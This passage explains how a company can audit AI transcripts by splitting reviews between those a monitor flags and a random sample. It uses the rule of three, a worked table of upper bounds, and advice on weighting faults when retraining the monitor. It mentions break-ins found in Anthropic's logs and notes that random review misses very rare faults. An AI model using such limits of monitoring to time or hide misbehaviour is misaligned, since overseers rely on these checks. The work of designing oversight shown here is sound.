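A company that divides its reviews between suspicious and random transcripts also needs to know what it can conclude if the random ones contain no faults. If a share p of all transcripts is faulty, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true share is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 random transcripts are all sound, up to 0.3% of the rest could still be faulty. The rule requires a random sample, so it can't be applied to the transcripts a filter selected in Anthropic's search of 481 million.

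In this invented example, the company produces one million transcripts a month and can review 2,000. An AI monitor marks 20,000 as suspicious, and 5% of those are faulty. Of the other 980,000, 0.1% are faulty, or 980 transcripts, but the company doesn't know that number. It draws its random reviews from these unmarked transcripts. Every review takes the same amount of time, and reviewers recognize every fault without raising false alarms.

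| Random reviews | Suspicion-led reviews | Faults found on suspicion | Faults expected at random | Upper limit on unmarked faults if random reviews find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 200 | 1,800 | 90 | 0.2 | 14,700 |
| 600 | 1,400 | 70 | 0.6 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 2,940 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1,470 |

For every 100 random reviews, the company misses about five faults that it would otherwise have found. The first few hundred random reviews lower the upper limit on unmarked faults the most. If the logs stay similar from month to month, the company can combine its samples. With 200 random reviews a month, it would have 2,400 after a year. If none of them contained a fault, the limit would be about 1,225 unmarked faults a month, which is lower than after a single month of only random reviews. The company could therefore sensibly keep 10% of its reviews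 random permanently, with a larger share at the start or after a major change to the models.

The company would probably find two or three faults in those 2,400 transcripts. With the 10% split, each fault found at random represents about 4,900 in the unmarked logs, while each fault found on suspicion represents about 11 in the marked ones. The company should use these weights when it retrains its monitor, or the monitor will learn almost entirely from the kinds of faults it already marks. Estimates based on two or three faults are very imprecise, so the company should also read the transcripts with these faults closely and search the logs for similar cases.

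In practice, reviewers miss some faults. If they catch only half of the seeded faults, the upper limits double. Random review is also poor at finding faults as rare as the break-ins in Anthropic's logs.
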